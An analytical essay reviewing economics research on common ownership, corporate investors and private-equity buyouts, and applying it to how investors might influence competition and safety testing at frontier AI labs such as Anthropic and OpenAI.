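The best-known study of shared investors, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, examined US airline routes from 2001 to 2014. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in several competing airlines. A fund that owns shares in two rivals loses money when they undercut each other, so airlines with the same owners might compete less. The paper found that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

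The theory behind the paper gives each company a weight for how much it cares about a rival's profit. In simplified form:

*weight on a rival = sum of (votes in own company × share of rival's profit) ÷ sum of (votes in own company × share of own profit)*

Both sums include every shareholder. Suppose one fund has 10% of the votes and profits of two airlines, another investor has 50% of the first airline and none of the second, and the remaining shareholders are tiny. The first airline's weight on its rival's profit is then 0.01 ÷ 0.26, or about 4%, so its managers would treat a dollar of the rival's profit as worth about four cents.

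For Anthropic, the same formula gives a weight of about 0.4% on OpenAI's profits, assuming a hypothetical 2% MGX stake in OpenAI. Amazon owns shares in both labs but adds nothing to the numerator because it has no votes at Anthropic. MGX has about 1% of Anthropic's general vote, so the 2% stake would add 0.0002. The founders have 50.1% of the vote and about 10% of the profits, which adds about 0.05 to the denominator. Financial funds that own both labs would raise the weight slightly. If common ownership works through votes, as the formula assumes, it should barely affect how Anthropic treats OpenAI.

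The airline result is also contested. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in a 2022 paper, "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry." They found that the original study's measure, which combines shareholders' stakes with the airlines' market shares on each route, was linked to fares only through the market shares. An earlier reanalysis by Pauline Kennedy and colleagues also found no effect on fares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu published a reply defending their result.

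Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson tested the idea on the American breakfast cereal industry, whose main companies also have large shareholders in common. Prices were more consistent with companies maximising only their own profits than with companies also giving weight to their rivals' profits.

Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz (2023) found that managers' pay depends less on company performance where common ownership is higher. Managers with less to gain from beating rivals may compete less hard, even if shareholders never ask them to. This explanation is hard to apply to Anthropic or xAI, whose founders have very large stakes.

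If common ownership did soften competition between labs, it would probably be good for safety, even though customers might pay more. A pension fund with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic gains nothing when one rushes out a model just to take customers from the other. But common ownership by a supplier could intensify the race. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to both labs and earns more if they race.

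### Start-ups funded by possible rivals

Studies of young companies come closer to the labs' situation, because investors in young companies decide whether to keep funding them. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), by Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, followed drug start-ups and the venture capital firms behind them. When a firm owned shares in two start-ups with competing projects, it tended to withhold money from the one that was behind or steer that start-up towards other work. Li, Liu and Taylor saw this as partly useful, because it avoided paying twice for similar research.

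An investor in several AI labs could do the same and reduce the number of companies racing at the frontier. MGX has done the opposite so far by funding three competing labs. AI investors may expect several labs to succeed, whereas two drugs for the same disease often compete for one market.

Corporate investors don't generally seem to slow down the start-ups they back. Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian (2014) compared companies that had corporate investors before going public with companies that had only ordinary venture capital. The corporate-backed companies produced about 27% more patents in the three years before going public and about 45% more in the first years afterwards, although they were younger and less profitable. The researchers attribute this to corporate investors' better technical knowledge and greater tolerance for failure. Corporate investors may also have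 been better at choosing inventive companies, in which case the figures overstate their effect unless the study's adjustments accounted for that.

Patient investors would help a lab that wants more time for testing. But a corporate investor that tolerates years of losses for the sake of new technology may still be impatient to sell a finished product.

Research on how owners affect safety mostly concerns buyouts, in which the new owner gets full control. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms. They estimated that death rates among short-stay patients rose by about 11%, and found that nurse staffing fell. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021), however, found that workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought listed American companies. So owners with full control can make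 a company more or less safe. Of the five frontier labs, only Google DeepMind has such an owner, along with xAI if one counts Musk.

None of this research is about AI labs, and no published study appears to test whether investors change how a frontier lab handles safety. The central banks' count of circular deals comes closest in scale, but it covers money and trade, not safety.

### What data would settle it

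The most useful record would list every major release, with the original planned date, the actual date, the reason for any change and the time spent on safety testing. Labs already have most of this information. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to collect it, if their agreement allows them to publish release schedules.

Researchers could check whether labs test for less time when a funding deadline is close. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing takes 30 days on average, typically varies by 15 days either way, and gets a week shorter near a deadline. A study would need about 72 releases near a deadline and 72 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gray Swan lists 78 model reports from all developers. Releases from one lab aren't independent, so the real requirement would be higher, and meeting it would probably take years of data from many companies.

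Knowing the terms of investors' contracts would help answer this question sooner. If Anthropic tested for less time just before one of Google's funding deadlines, but not for other releases that year, that would be evidence that investors influence a lab's conduct, even though it came from only one lab. If testing got shorter whenever a rival released something, investors would probably not be the reason.

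Researchers also need changes of ownership that had nothing to do with safety. A study of airline fares used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. Anthropic has had one such change, when the bankrupt FTX had to sell its stake in 2024. The stake was too small to give FTX control, and Anthropic already had much larger backers, so the sale was unlikely to affect the lab's conduct much. A forced sale by a major supplier, for example under a competition ruling against Amazon or Microsoft, would be far more informative. It would be especially so if the supplier kept its contracts with the lab, because any change in the lab's behaviour could then be attributed to the shares alone.
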